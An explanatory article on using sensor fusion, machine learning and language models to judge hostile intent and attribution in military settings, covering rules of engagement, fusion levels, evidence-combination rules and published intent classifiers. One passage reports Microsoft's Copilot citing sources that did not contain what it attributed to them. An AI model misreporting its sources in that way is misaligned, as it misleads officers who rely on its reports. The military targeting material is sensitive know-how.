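# AI and sensor fusion for detecting and attributing hostile intent in military planning

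## What hostile intent is and how militaries judge it

Armed forces watch for attack with radar, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted signals, and the position reports that ships and airliners broadcast. Sensor fusion combines such data into one estimate of what is present and what it is doing. Machine-learning software trained on past examples does part of this work. It sorts radar returns, labels vehicles in images and picks out unusual tracks (a track is the estimated path of one object over time). Commanders and planners also want to know two things that a map of objects does not show: whether an aircraft, ship, army or government means to attack and, after an attack, who carried it out.

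The term "hostile intent" has two meanings in this field. In rules of engagement, the orders that set out when military units may use force, it means the threat of an imminent use of force. In military planning, it means an adversary's intention to attack, which it may hold months before acting. A method that helps a ship's captain judge whether an approaching jet is about to attack may therefore be no use to intelligence staff judging whether a neighbour's troop movements point to a later attack.

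### Capability, opportunity and intent

Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* (2006), a keynote paper for a NATO research meeting, sets out a common way to break down a threat. Following earlier work by Little and Rogova, it treats a threat as the product of capability, opportunity and intent. Capability means having the weapon, the skills to use it and the means to deliver it. Opportunity is access to a vulnerable target. Intent covers the adversary's objectives (Steinberg lists security, wealth, prestige and revenge), its choice of means, and the targets and effects it wants. If any of the three is missing, there is no threat. For example, an allied destroyer sailing alongside another ship has the capability and opportunity to sink it, but is not a threat because it has no intent to do so.

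Capability and opportunity leave physical traces. A satellite can photograph missile launchers, and a radar can measure how far a bomber is from a ship. Intent is harder to assess because no sensor can measure an actor's goals. Steinberg sorts facts about an actor into physical, informational and perceptual ones, and puts goals, plans, priorities and beliefs in the perceptual group. Analysts infer these from movements, communications, informants' reports and the politics of the moment. The distinction between intent and the other two is not quite exact, since opportunity depends partly on what the adversary believes about the target's weaknesses, and an intercepted order to attack is close to direct evidence of intent. But such intercepts are rare, and an adversary can fake them.

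Judging intent is also difficult because each side must estimate how the other sees it, which Steinberg represents as a set of nested estimates. Suppose a coastal battery switches on the radar that guides its missiles. Its crew may be about to fire, or they may think they are about to be attacked, and the radar emission is the same in both cases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that military decision software has a related problem, because human behaviour can be observed only indirectly and data on it are therefore hard to use well. It adds that a question such as "What will the enemy do?" carries some uncertainty that no amount of data removes.

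### Hostile act and hostile intent in the rules of engagement

US forces take their baseline definitions from the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a partly censored copy after a freedom-of-information request. Commanders tailor these rules to the mission, region and threat, but *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still describes the 2005 rules as the backbone of US practice.

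Under the rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force against any of them. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, that would stop US forces from carrying out their mission. Personnel at any level may decide that a use of force is imminent, based on all the facts known to them at the time. Imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

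Both a hostile act and a finding of hostile intent give a unit commander the right and the obligation to act in self-defence. After a hostile act, the commander responds to something that has already happened. On a finding of hostile intent, the commander fires first, based on a prediction, and if it is wrong, the other side was not attacking. Several conditions limit the harm. When time and circumstances permit, US forces should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. The authority to use force lasts only while the hostile conduct continues, and the force should not exceed what a decisive response requires.

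The rules also provide for a "declared hostile force". Once the appropriate authority has declared a force hostile, US troops may engage it without observing any hostile act or intent. The person firing then has to establish that the target belongs to that force, rather than judge its intent.

Anyone hoping to turn the definition into software will notice that the rules offer no checklist. "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent", according to the enclosure on air operations, which leaves the matter to the commander's best judgement of intelligence, political and military factors, and technology. The Department of Defense withheld the sample indicators that follow this sentence. It did release several factors to weigh before firing on an airborne object:

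- the difficulty of identifying it, by eye or electronically
- the presence of civilian aircraft
- whether it has a crew at all
- the need to let defectors through safely
- the chance that the aircraft is in distress or the crew is lost
- the chance that hijackers have control of it

Most of these are innocent explanations for behaviour that looks threatening on a radar screen.

Gaston (2017) notes that reading "imminent" broadly gives soldiers flexibility to meet real dangers but also leads them to label harmless people as threats. In Afghanistan, international forces killed civilians who came too close to a checkpoint or convoy, ran away when troops approached, or were tending irrigation ditches. Ambiguous rules are also dangerous, and the encyclopedia entry *Rules of Engagement* lists them among the causes of the USS Vincennes' destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988.

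Judgements of hostile intent can depend heavily on context. In May 2026, on a day when Iran had fired on American warships, US defence officials told Fox News that commanders in the Persian Gulf could strike if they saw missile launchers moving or missiles being loaded onto their rails. The Yeshiva World's *Countdown to Conflict* relayed their remarks, including one official's statement that "We don't have to wait until Iran fires first". Mediafax's *Pentagonul schimbă regulile de angajament în Strâmtoarea Ormuz*, relaying Axios, described the permitted targets more narrowly, as those that pose an immediate threat to ships in the Strait of Hormuz. A missile on a rail is evidence of capability, and its distance from the shipping lane is evidence of opportunity. The officials inferred intent from what Iran had done earlier that day. That may well have been reasonable, but the same image of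 a missile on a rail would support a much weaker conclusion in a quiet month.

American guidance on drones departs further from the core definition of hostile intent. RTTNews' *Inter-Agency Task Force Announces Guidance To Counter Drone Threats* (2026) reports that commanders of bases inside the United States may now treat an unauthorised drone flight as a surveillance threat before the drone crosses the perimeter. Spying on a base is not an imminent use of force, so a drone can count as a threat under this guidance without meeting the definition of hostile intent.

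### Three questions

People often run together three judgements that rest on different evidence.

The question *What is it?* concerns identity, such as whether an aircraft is a fighter or an airliner, or whether a building is a barracks or a clinic. Imagery, radar and transponder signals provide direct evidence, but old records and crowded surroundings can still prevent a correct identification. Identification needs the most care where civilian and military sites are next to each other. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a strike in the Iranian city of Minab hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon opened an investigation.

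Intent is what a contact means to do. Correctly identifying the contact does not settle its intent, because a fighter may be attacking, patrolling, probing a radar or defecting.

Attribution means determining which actor carried out or directed an act, and whether the act was deliberate. Steinberg lists finding the "responsible country/organization" as a separate task from working out the intended target or the size of a raid. Attribution can remain unresolved even when the attacker's nationality is clear. The title of AGSI's *Who Authorized Iranian Strikes Against U.S. Vessels?* identifies the country whose forces struck US Navy ships on 7 July but leaves open who gave the order.

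After an undersea cable is damaged, investigators may know which ship dragged its anchor across it and still not know whether the crew did it on purpose or whether a government asked them to.

### Three time scales

The time available changes what evidence a judge of intent can gather and who that judge is.

When an aircraft or missile closes on a ship, the crew has seconds, or a few minutes at best, to decide. They have its speed, course, height, and radio and radar emissions, along with any intelligence received beforehand. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress et al., 2020) starts from this constraint and divides the time the incoming threat leaves among detecting, deciding and engaging.

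When a vessel loiters over a cable, a coastguard has hours or days to judge its intent. It can look up the owner, study earlier voyages, call the master by radio and send a patrol boat. The judgement is still difficult because ships also loiter for ordinary reasons, such as fishing, engine repairs or waiting for a berth.

A force massing at a border gives weeks or months of evidence, as Russia's did before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Intelligence services watch for signs such as fuel, ammunition, field hospitals, cancelled leave and diplomatic messages, and call this work "indications and warning". The evidence is plentiful, but hostile intent may not yet exist, because a government can assemble an army before deciding whether to use it, and can change its mind late.

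Steinberg divides an air strike into four stages: strategic preparation, attack preparation, the attack itself and its aftermath. As the strike develops, the defender moves from strategic warning to detecting launch activity, and then to tracking, identifying and engaging the aircraft. A false conclusion at the strategic stage can influence every later one, because a crew who expect an attack will interpret an ambiguous track accordingly.

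### One aircraft through the fusion levels

Engineers usually describe sensor fusion with the JDL model, named after the US Joint Directors of Laboratories. The model dates from the early 1990s and was revised in 1998 and 2004 (Blasch, Steinberg and colleagues, *Revisiting the JDL model for information exploitation*, 2013). In Steinberg and Bowman's revised terms (*Revisions to the JDL Data Fusion Model*), levels 0 to 4 cover signals, entities (objects), situations, impacts and the fusion process itself, respectively. Level 3 was originally called threat assessment, and many people still use that name.

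Suppose a warship's radar detects an object 60 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres a second. The object will be overhead in four minutes.

At **level 0 (signal)**, the receiver registers an echo, and the crew know its strength, direction and delay. If they conclude that an object caused it, rather than waves or a flock of birds, they are already making an inference, though a well-tested one.

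At level 1, the object level, software joins successive radar echoes into a track by using the aircraft's motion to predict where the next echo will appear. If an aircraft moves one kilometre during the four seconds between radar sweeps, the software searches a small region about a kilometre further along, called a validation gate, and ignores echoes outside it. This gives the aircraft's position and speed with a known margin of error. The type of aircraft is less certain, because identifying it depends on a transponder reply, a flight plan or the aircraft's own radar emissions. A missing reply is equally consistent with a bomber, a broken transponder and a badly aimed query.

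**Level 2, situation.** The software now relates the aircraft to other things: the ship, an airline route, a second aircraft behind it. Facts about the aircraft alone cannot supply these relations. Steinberg's comparison is that knowing a person to be healthy, wealthy and wise does not reveal whom that person married. He writes each relation as a unit of information

(*r*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *h*, *k*, *p*)

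where *r* is the relation, the *x*'s are the things related, *h* is the place, *k* the time and *p* the probability. The warship's system might hold (closing on, aircraft, ship, *h*, *k*, 0.99) and (targeting, aircraft, ship, *h*, *k*, 0.30). In a database the two entries look alike. The 0.99 comes from geometry, however, while the 0.30 comes from somebody's model of how attacking pilots behave. The notation also allows one unit to sit inside another, so that "the pilot believes that the ship is about to fire" can be an entry too, with a probability that is harder still to justify.

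At **Level 3, threat**, the system or an officer forecasts what the aircraft will do. If it is attacking, the forecast covers when it could release a weapon and what it would hit. If the crew are lost, the forecast covers how they will respond to the ship's warning. It must also include the ship's own moves, because aiming a fire-control radar at the aircraft may provoke the reaction that the captain fears. The resulting judgement combines capability, opportunity and intent, and hardly any of it is directly observed.

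**Level 4, process refinement.** The crew look for weak points in their picture of the situation and gather more information. They point a camera at the aircraft, ask a patrolling fighter to inspect it, or call it on the radio. A radio warning gives the pilot a chance to turn away, and the response is also evidence of intent. If the pilot answers and changes course, the aircraft is probably not hostile. Silence is inconclusive, because the pilot may be listening on another frequency.

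Steinberg acknowledges that quality drops from object assessment to situation and threat assessment. Object assessment has strong, mostly physical causal models and tight limits on which evidence is relevant, while the other two have weak causal models of human and group behaviour, and relevant evidence may come from anywhere. CSET makes a similar distinction between predictions based on physical laws and predictions about people.

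### Decision support and its errors

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary on a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, illustrates how the outputs of such systems are expanding. A descriptive output classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A more ambitious one predicts, with 85% confidence, that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends artillery. That single percentage covers the vehicle's type, its allegiance and whether it poses a threat, so a user cannot tell which of the three is in doubt.

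A false alarm occurs when a system flags something as hostile that is not, such as when the warship's system marks an airliner as an attacker. A miss occurs when the system fails to flag something hostile, such as when it marks an attacker as an airliner. If nothing else about the system changes, lowering the score at which it raises an alert reduces misses but increases false alarms.

The people using the system also make errors. Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output, as when an officer follows wrong advice or overlooks a danger because the machine did not flag it. The ICRC warns that this is especially likely when the output fits what the user already expected. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting the machine's advice when it is right.

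## How sensor data become an estimate of intent

A radar echo becomes a "hostile" label on a commander's screen in six steps: detection, association, state estimation, classification, inference of intent and display. The first three are mature engineering, while the later ones depend increasingly on assumptions about behaviour. An early mistake carries through to the later steps, and the display often does not show that the point was ever in doubt.

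### From echo to track

A radar receiver constantly picks up noise, so the software registers a detection only where the received power exceeds a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false detections from noise and waves, but it also causes the radar to miss more small and distant objects. Even a high threshold lets some false detections through. If a radar checks a million cells of range and bearing on each sweep, and each empty cell has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false detection, the radar will report about one false detection per sweep, or about 900 an hour at one sweep every four seconds.

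Association decides which detection belongs to which track. The validation gate rules out most candidates, but two echoes can fall inside one gate, or one echo can fall inside two. A common solution is to choose the set of pairings with the smallest total distance between predicted and measured positions. Phantoms seldom last, because they do not reappear where a moving object would. Track swaps are more dangerous. If a fighter and an airliner cross close together, the software may continue each track with the other's echoes, and the airliner then inherits the fighter's origin, its earlier turns and any label an operator gave it. Much research on fusion starts after association. For example, *An Evidence Hierarchy for Bayesian Object Classification via OSINT-Aided Heterogeneous Sensor Fusion* (Nausner and Hubner, 2026) assumes that an earlier step has grouped each object's detections.

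State estimation blends where the object should be with where the sensor puts it. The usual tool, the Kalman filter, weights the two by their uncertainty. For a single quantity such as range:

new estimate = prediction + *G* × (measurement − prediction), with *G* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the measurement. The aircraft in the earlier example is 60 kilometres away and closing at 250 metres a second. After one four-second sweep, the filter predicts a range of 59,000 metres, with a standard error of 100 metres. The radar measures 58,800 metres, with a standard error of 50. *G* is then 10,000 / 12,500, or 0.8, so the new estimate is 58,840 metres and its standard error drops to about 45.

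A full filter does the same for position and velocity in three dimensions. It must calculate speed and climb rate from changes in position, so these are less certain than the position itself, and the estimate lags when a pilot suddenly turns or dives. This uncertainty and lag matter because people infer an attack from facts such as "turning towards us" and "descending".

### Classifying the object

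Classification asks what type of object made the track. Nausner and Hubner work through a Bayesian answer for chemical, nuclear, explosive and similar hazards on the ground, and the same arithmetic would serve for aircraft. They distinguish direct evidence, which names a type, from indicative evidence, which shows only that something is there. Contextual evidence concerns the surroundings, such as how common each type is in that kind of place. The probability of type *t*, given the detections *Z* and the region *r*, is

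*P*(*t* | *Z*, *r*) ∝ *P*(*t* | *r*) × *P*(*Z*₁ | *t*) × *P*(*Z*₂ | *t*) × …

The first factor is the regional prior, and each later factor is the likelihood of one sensor's report if the object is of type *t*.

One of their simulated sensors detects types A, B and C with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. Suppose it reports type B with a confidence of 0.8. The likelihood for B is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, where the second product allows for the chance that the detection was clutter. For A it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and for C 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. In a region where the priors for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the report gives type B a probability of 64%. In a region where the priors are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the same report gives B 36% and C 35%.

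In the simulations, this method identified the correct type 95% of the time, compared with 79% for a simpler scheme in which each sensor chose the most likely type and the majority won. The multiplication is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent of each other for a given type, and the errors of real sensors often aren't.

A Bayesian network extends the calculation to intent. It is a diagram of variables (intent, aircraft type, heading, radar emissions, reply to a radio call) in which each variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that influence it. Once the heading and emissions are known, the software uses these tables to calculate the probability of each possible intent. Engineers can fill in the tables for aircraft type by flying known aircraft past the radar. The tables for intent require estimates of how often attackers fly straight in with their radars on,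 and how often lost or curious pilots do the same. These estimates usually come from expert judgement because there are few real attacks to count.

### Scoring cues as naval officers do

Another approach is to directly copy how experts judge intent. After the Vincennes disaster and the opposite failure aboard the USS Stark, whose crew did not recognise a real threat, the US Navy became interested in how its crews judged aircraft. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises a series of studies of Navy personnel who had served at sea in air-defence roles for an average of three and a half years.

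The studies identified 18 cues, of which a participant typically used between 6 and 13. Six carried the most weight:

- the country the aircraft probably came from
- its reply to the electronic "friend or foe" query
- intelligence reports
- altitude
- whether it was near a commercial air lane
- its radar emissions

Speed and range are not among the six, although both are easy to measure and both figure heavily in the automated methods described below.

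Participants first guessed what kind of aircraft they were looking at, rather than adding up the evidence. From that guess they took a template, which consisted of the values they expected for each cue and a starting threat rating. They then checked the cues against the template. In about 36% of the cases where a value did not fit, they came up with an explanation that reconciled it with the template. Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that anyone switched templates when the data conflicted. A single surprising value in one of the six main cues could change the threat rating, while the overall pattern counted for less.

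The resulting algorithm follows the same routine. It checks the six main cues and stops if they all match the template. If one does not, it checks further cues until the overall fit is good enough again or the cues run out. The value of each cue changes the threat rating, which runs from 1 to 7. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8. The algorithm's ratings correlated at 0.708 with those of 17 experienced participants, so the two share about half their variation. Like the participants, it rated enemy tracks as more threatening than friendly ones. But the correlation measures agreement with officers rather than accuracy, and because the algorithm works from one fixed template, it also copies their habit of sticking to a first guess.

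The same research produced guidelines for display, the last step in the chain. Liebhaber and Feher recommend showing every cue with its raw value and a bar, with evidence that raises the threat on one side and evidence that lowers it on the other. They also recommend showing the rating's history and any earlier track numbers, since one aircraft can receive several. They advise using the words High, Medium and Low instead of a figure, because air-defence officers felt that a number implied more precision than a threat rating has. Liebhaber and Feher did not test whether the display improved decisions.

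### Combining evidence that disagrees

Bayesian methods require a source to divide all its belief among the possibilities. A sensor with no useful data must report 50% hostile and 50% non-hostile, the same as a sensor with strong but balanced evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory avoids this by letting a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. Each source assigns a mass between 0 and 1 to each set of possibilities. The masses add up to 1, and the empty set gets 0. With two possibilities, the other sets are {hostile}, {non-hostile} and {hostile, non-hostile}, and mass on the last one means "undecided".

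Dempster's rule combines two sources, *m*₁ and *m*₂, by multiplying every mass of one by every mass of the other. Each product goes to the set *A* that the two sets *B* and *C* have in common:

*m*(*A*) = [Σ *m*₁(*B*) *m*₂(*C*) over all *B* ∩ *C* = *A*] / (1 − *K*)

*K* = Σ *m*₁(*B*) *m*₂(*C*) over all *B* ∩ *C* = ∅

*K* is the conflict, the sum of the products whose sets have nothing in common. Dempster's rule discards *K* and scales up the rest. Yager's variant adds *K* to the undecided mass instead of rescaling, which treats disagreement as a form of ignorance.

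Suppose a radar-based source assigns 0.6 to hostile, 0.1 to non-hostile and 0.3 to undecided, while a source based on radio intercepts assigns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are:

| | Source 2: hostile 0.2 | Source 2: non-hostile 0.5 | Source 2: undecided 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source 1: hostile 0.6** | 0.12 hostile | 0.30 conflict | 0.18 hostile |
| **Source 1: non-hostile 0.1** | 0.02 conflict | 0.05 non-hostile | 0.03 non-hostile |
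| **Source 1: undecided 0.3** | 0.06 hostile | 0.15 non-hostile | 0.09 undecided |

Combining the evidence assigns 0.36 to hostile, 0.23 to non-hostile and 0.09 to undecided. The remaining 0.32 is conflict between the sources. Dempster's rule divides the first three values by 0.68 so that they sum to 1, while Yager's rule adds the 0.32 to undecided.

| Rule | Hostile | Non-hostile | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
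| Dempster | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Yager | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

From the same sensor data, a screen that shows only the leading label will display "hostile" under Dempster's rule and "undecided" under Yager's. A commander who sees "hostile" may prepare to fire, while one who sees "undecided" may look again. Many systems split the undecided mass equally between the possibilities to obtain a single probability. The probability of hostile intent is then about 60% under Dempster's rule and 57% under Yager's, so the difference nearly disappears and the commander can no longer see that the sources disagreed.

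Neither Dempster's rule nor Yager's rule is safe in every case. Suppose one source assigns 99% belief to a bomber, another assigns 99% to an airliner, and each assigns the remaining 1% to a decoy. Dempster's rule then assigns 100% belief to a decoy, because that is the only possibility both sources support. Yager's rule assigns almost all the belief to "unknown", which is more sensible but gives a pilot no basis for action.

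The result of Yager's rule also depends on the order of the reports when software combines them one at a time. If a third source assigns the same masses as source 1, Yager's rule gives 0.57 for hostile when the reports arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, and 0.40 when the dissenting source 2 arrives last. Dempster's rule gives 0.75 in either order. That consistency is an advantage, but the 0.75 rests on treating the third report as independent evidence, which it may not be.

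### Learning hostile behaviour from examples

Researchers can train a model on examples instead of writing rules, and early maritime systems show why they wanted to. *Hostile Intent Enumeration using Soft Computing Techniques* (Biswas and Nene, 2014) describes a Lockheed Martin tool that highlighted every vessel matching a template the operator had picked, such as speeding. It also describes a 2012 patent by Jeffrey Nickerson and Toshihiko Matsuka for calculating a probability of hostility from a vessel's distance to a protected target, its distance to other likely destinations and the inefficiency of its route. Biswas and Nene objected that such formulas fix in advance what hostile movement looks like and so cannot adapt to new tactics.

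*Hostile Intent Identification by Movement Pattern Analysis* (2015) proposed a small neural network that took the coordinates of every object on a simulated maritime radar and returned a hostility score for each. The experiment used five objects and 494 recorded situations. Because an attacker might appear under any index number, the network was trained on all 120 orderings of the objects in each situation. It classified every test case correctly. This result may overstate the network's accuracy, because the data seem to have been split randomly into training and test sets after the reordering, which could put shuffled copies of one situation in both. Despite the paper's title, the inputs were positions at a single moment, and speed and direction were only possible additions.

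Later work uses a sequence of moments as input. *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets* (Teng, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses 12 successive time steps, each with 16 features, including height, speed, distance, heading, type of manoeuvre, and whether radars and jammers are on. The network sorts each sequence into one of seven intents: attack, feint, penetration, surveillance, reconnaissance, electronic interference or retreat.

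The "GRU" in the title stands for gated recurrent unit, a network that reads the steps in order and carries a memory forward. At each step it computes

*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ *h̃*ₜ

where *h*ₜ₋₁ is the old memory, *h̃*ₜ a proposed new one and *z*ₜ a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current data. When *z*ₜ is near 0, the old memory survives almost unchanged. When it is near 1, the new observation replaces it. This allows the network to hold on to an early event, such as a radar switching on, through several uneventful steps. LSTM networks (long short-term memory) do the same job with more gates. Teng and colleagues run one unit forwards and another backwards over the sequence, then add an attention layer, which gives more weight to the features that proved informative in training.

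The model scored 89.7% in simulation, 2.9 points higher than an LSTM. Air-warfare experts supplied the knowledge behind the labels, so the score measures how well the network reproduces expert judgement of simulated flights. One input, a "combat capability factor", combines an aircraft's manoeuvrability, weapons, sensors and range. The model can therefore rate a better-armed aircraft as more hostile than another flying the same path.

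The word "intent" sometimes refers only to predicted motion. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) describes an LSTM-based "Intent Prediction Module". The module is trained to minimise the squared error between the enemy's predicted and actual position and heading at the next time step. This forecast is useful in a dogfight, but it does not identify what the pilot wants.

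### Asking which goal explains the moves

Plan recognition starts from a list of possible goals and asks which one best explains what the object has done so far. Xia, Chen and Fang (2023), in *Air Combat Intention Recognition with Incomplete Information*, give the reasoning behind it: a given purpose requires certain positions, speeds and manoeuvres, so the moves are evidence of the purpose. In probabilistic form,

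*P*(goal | moves) ∝ *P*(goal) × *P*(moves | goal)

and the second factor shrinks as the moves become a less efficient way of reaching the goal.

Suppose a boat enters a harbour at a point 10 kilometres from its usual berth and 9 kilometres from an anchored tanker. It travels 8 kilometres in a straight line, which leaves it 6 kilometres from the berth and 1 kilometre from the tanker. If it is heading for the berth, its trip will total 14 kilometres, 4 more than necessary. If it is heading for the tanker, it has taken the shortest route, so the tanker is a much better explanation of its path. But the crew may be delivering food, and the same path fits a delivery as well as an attack. To distinguish between them, the analyst must find a move that only an attacker would make or rely on the prior probability of each. This method can also only select a goal from the list of candidates, even if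 a goal not on the list fits the path better.

An opponent who knows the method can also choose moves that suggest a false goal. Xia and colleagues try to address this in simulated duels between fighter aircraft. They predict the enemy's next state with a GRU (a type of recurrent neural network), match the prediction against rules that a decision tree extracted from incomplete records, and then use a separate function to screen out feigned attacks.

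### A complete system, and what its accuracy means

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) combines several of these methods in one system. India's Aeronautical Development Agency funded the work and advised on how the targets behave. The system is meant for a combat aircraft and must assess other objects within seconds, so it processes the data in one-second windows of 50 measurements each.

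The first half identifies which of eight types is present: air-to-air missile, bomber, airliner, civilian helicopter, military helicopter, fighter, small civilian aircraft or small drone. Three classifiers each classify every window. A support vector machine and a simple neural network use summary statistics, such as the mean and spread of each measurement, while an LSTM uses the raw sequence. On its own, the support vector machine is right in 76% of windows, the simple neural network in 81% and the LSTM in 74%.

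The system multiplies each classifier's probabilities by the classifier's accuracy to get Dempster-Shafer masses, and leaves the rest undecided. If the network with 81% accuracy gives "bomber" a probability of 0.60, "bomber" gets a mass of 0.49, and 0.19 goes to "could be any of the eight types". Because the classifiers often confuse bombers with airliners and civilian with military helicopters, Bhutia and colleagues add a shared set for each pair. The closer the two masses in a pair are, the more of their total moves to the shared set. If bomber has 0.45 and airliner 0.35, the shared set receives 0.70, leaving about 0.06 for bomber and 0.04 for airliner.

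Their combination rule is a compromise between Dempster's and Yager's. When one classifier favours a bomber and another an airliner, the rule assigns the conflicting belief to "bomber or airliner" instead of discarding it, as Dempster's does, or spreading it over all eight types, as Yager's does. The system uses this rule to combine the three classifiers, then merges the result with that of the previous window, so belief builds up over time. Accuracy on type reaches 88%, compared with 85% with Dempster's rule.

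The second half estimates intent from geometry. Three rules, drawn from fighter pilots' doctrine, define an attacking manoeuvre:

1. The distance between the target and the observer is shrinking.
2. The target's nose points towards the observer, within an angle that depends on their relative positions.
3. If the target is behind the observer, the two headings differ by less than 90 degrees.

For each window the system computes the share of time steps that satisfy each rule. It adds three numbers that express how much of the belief about type falls into each of three threat levels, and a decision tree turns the six numbers into a label. The definitions of the labels amount to this:

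| Threat level and types | Attacking | Not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| I: bomber, missile, fighter | hostile | suspicious |
| II: military helicopter, small drone, unresolved type | hostile or suspicious (the definitions overlap) | non-hostile |
| III: airliner, civilian helicopter, small civilian aircraft | suspicious | non-hostile |

By these definitions, a fighter is never "non-hostile", even if it flies away, and an airliner is never "hostile". If the first half cannot determine whether an approaching aircraft is a bomber or an airliner, the belief goes to level II, where an approach can count as hostile. An airliner flying towards the observer may therefore receive a more threatening label because the system could not identify it.

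Intent can change within seconds, so old evidence may mislead. Bhutia and colleagues compare the belief masses from each new time window with the accumulated ones, and discard the accumulated evidence if the difference passes a threshold. Plain Dempster combination over time is only 85% accurate on intent because it gives early windows too much weight. The restart rule raises accuracy to 93%, the same as the decision tree alone with no combination over time. Combining windows under the restart rule does give greater confidence in each answer, but this helps a pilot only if the confidence is well calibrated, which the accuracy figures do not measure.

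The 88% and 93% figures are based on 4,000 computer-generated flight paths, 500 for each type and each 20 seconds long. The team generated them within limits it set for each type. It gave bombers and airliners the same turn rates and the same speed range, 75 to 105 metres a second, although a jet airliner cruises at more than twice that speed. Part of the confusion between the two types therefore comes from the simulated data, and real aircraft might be easier or harder to separate. By contrast, the limits set missiles apart from most other types by their climb rates, and small drones by their low speeds. The system identified over 95% of flights of these two types correctly and consistently from the first second.

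The scoring is also generous. For whole flights, "bomber or airliner" counts as correct if the object is either one. Under the new rule, the number of wrongly classified bomber windows fell from 475 to 251, but part of that drop may come from windows that moved from a wrong answer to a hedged one. Bhutia and colleagues argue, reasonably, that a pilot is better off with "either" than with a confident mistake, but that answer does not distinguish a bomber from an airliner.

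The intent figure calls for even more caution because the team used the same three rules to label the data and to produce inputs for the decision tree. It labelled a window "attacking" if the target was pointing at the observer and closing in. The tree therefore only had to recover this definition from the rules' results. Its errors probably come from mistakes about type and from windows in which the target satisfied the rules only part of the time. The simulated pilots had no purposes for the system to identify. Under this definition, an airliner whose route passes over the observer counts as attacking, and a bomber that releases a long-range missile no longer does once it turns for home.

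Within these limits, the method was fast in tests, taking 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per decision, and fairly robust to noise. Moderate random noise (0.3 on the team's scale) lowered accuracy on intent from 93% to 87%, and heavy noise (0.7) lowered it to 75%. Bhutia and colleagues state that the method handles one target at a time and does not model deception or cooperation between aircraft. They could not compare it directly with earlier systems because each research group had used its own private simulation and definitions of intent. *AeroIntent* (2026), a benchmark for recognising the missions of drones, is an attempt at a common test.

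### The language-model layer

Developers now place large language models on top of such systems. These models typically take in text, such as track summaries, intelligence reports, manuals and message logs, and produce text. They can find documents, rank them by relevance to a question, summarise them and draft a report.

Search usually works by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and a language model answers from them. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a version for image analysts of the Brazilian Air Force, who identify radars and command posts in reconnaissance photographs using a long technical manual. It runs on a laptop with no internet connection, as classified material requires. The software cuts the manual into overlapping passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, it retrieves the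 20 closest passages. A second model compares each of these with the question in detail and keeps at most five, and the language model writes an answer that cites them.

On a ten-question test about the manual, the system scored 8, the same as the analysts, and finished in 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took 26.5 on average. Only four analysts took part, and the questions covered the basics of antennas and electromagnetic waves, not how to identify a target in a photograph. Dantas and colleagues have not yet tested whether analysts work better with the system than without it.

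In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) tested Microsoft's Copilot on summarising and drafting. Copilot condensed thousands of lines of dialogue from a drone operation into a coherent incident report. It also gave different answers to the same questions on different days, and cited sources that did not contain what it attributed to them. They concluded that language models suit summarising and drafting, and that other software should handle real-time monitoring. Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so the error rates will have changed, but citations still need to be checked.

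Some researchers want the language model to estimate intent itself. *Enhancing Low-Altitude Airspace Security* (2025) proposes this for drones, using models that accept images and other sensor data as well as text. In the more common arrangement, the language model adds no measurements, and errors from the earlier steps carry through to its output. It can also hide how uncertain the earlier results were. In the earlier warship example, the two entries were closing on the ship (0.99) and targeting it (0.30). From these, a model might write "aircraft closing on and possibly targeting own ship". This is not exactly false, but an officer who reads it cannot tell that the second claim is more likely wrong than right.

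## Four views on relying on machine estimates of intent

In the earlier example, the warship's system gave a probability of 0.30 that the approaching aircraft was targeting the ship. Researchers, officers and lawyers disagree about how far to rely on such a figure. Some stress how much a staff would miss without the software. Others would use it only for tasks it has been tested on. A third, more sceptical group doubts that any amount of data can reveal an enemy's purpose. A fourth, made up mostly of lawyers, wants binding rules that keep the judgement with a person. These positions are partly compatible, and Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET, has written in support of two of them.

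### Speed and coverage

Supporters of wide use argue first that sensors collect more data than analysts can review. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military had more drone cameras than trained analysts to watch them, and some footage went unseen. Satellites widen the gap. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial imaging company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's pictures from its satellites. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Analysts don't need to study every picture of open ocean, but they have to choose which pictures to skip before knowing what they show.

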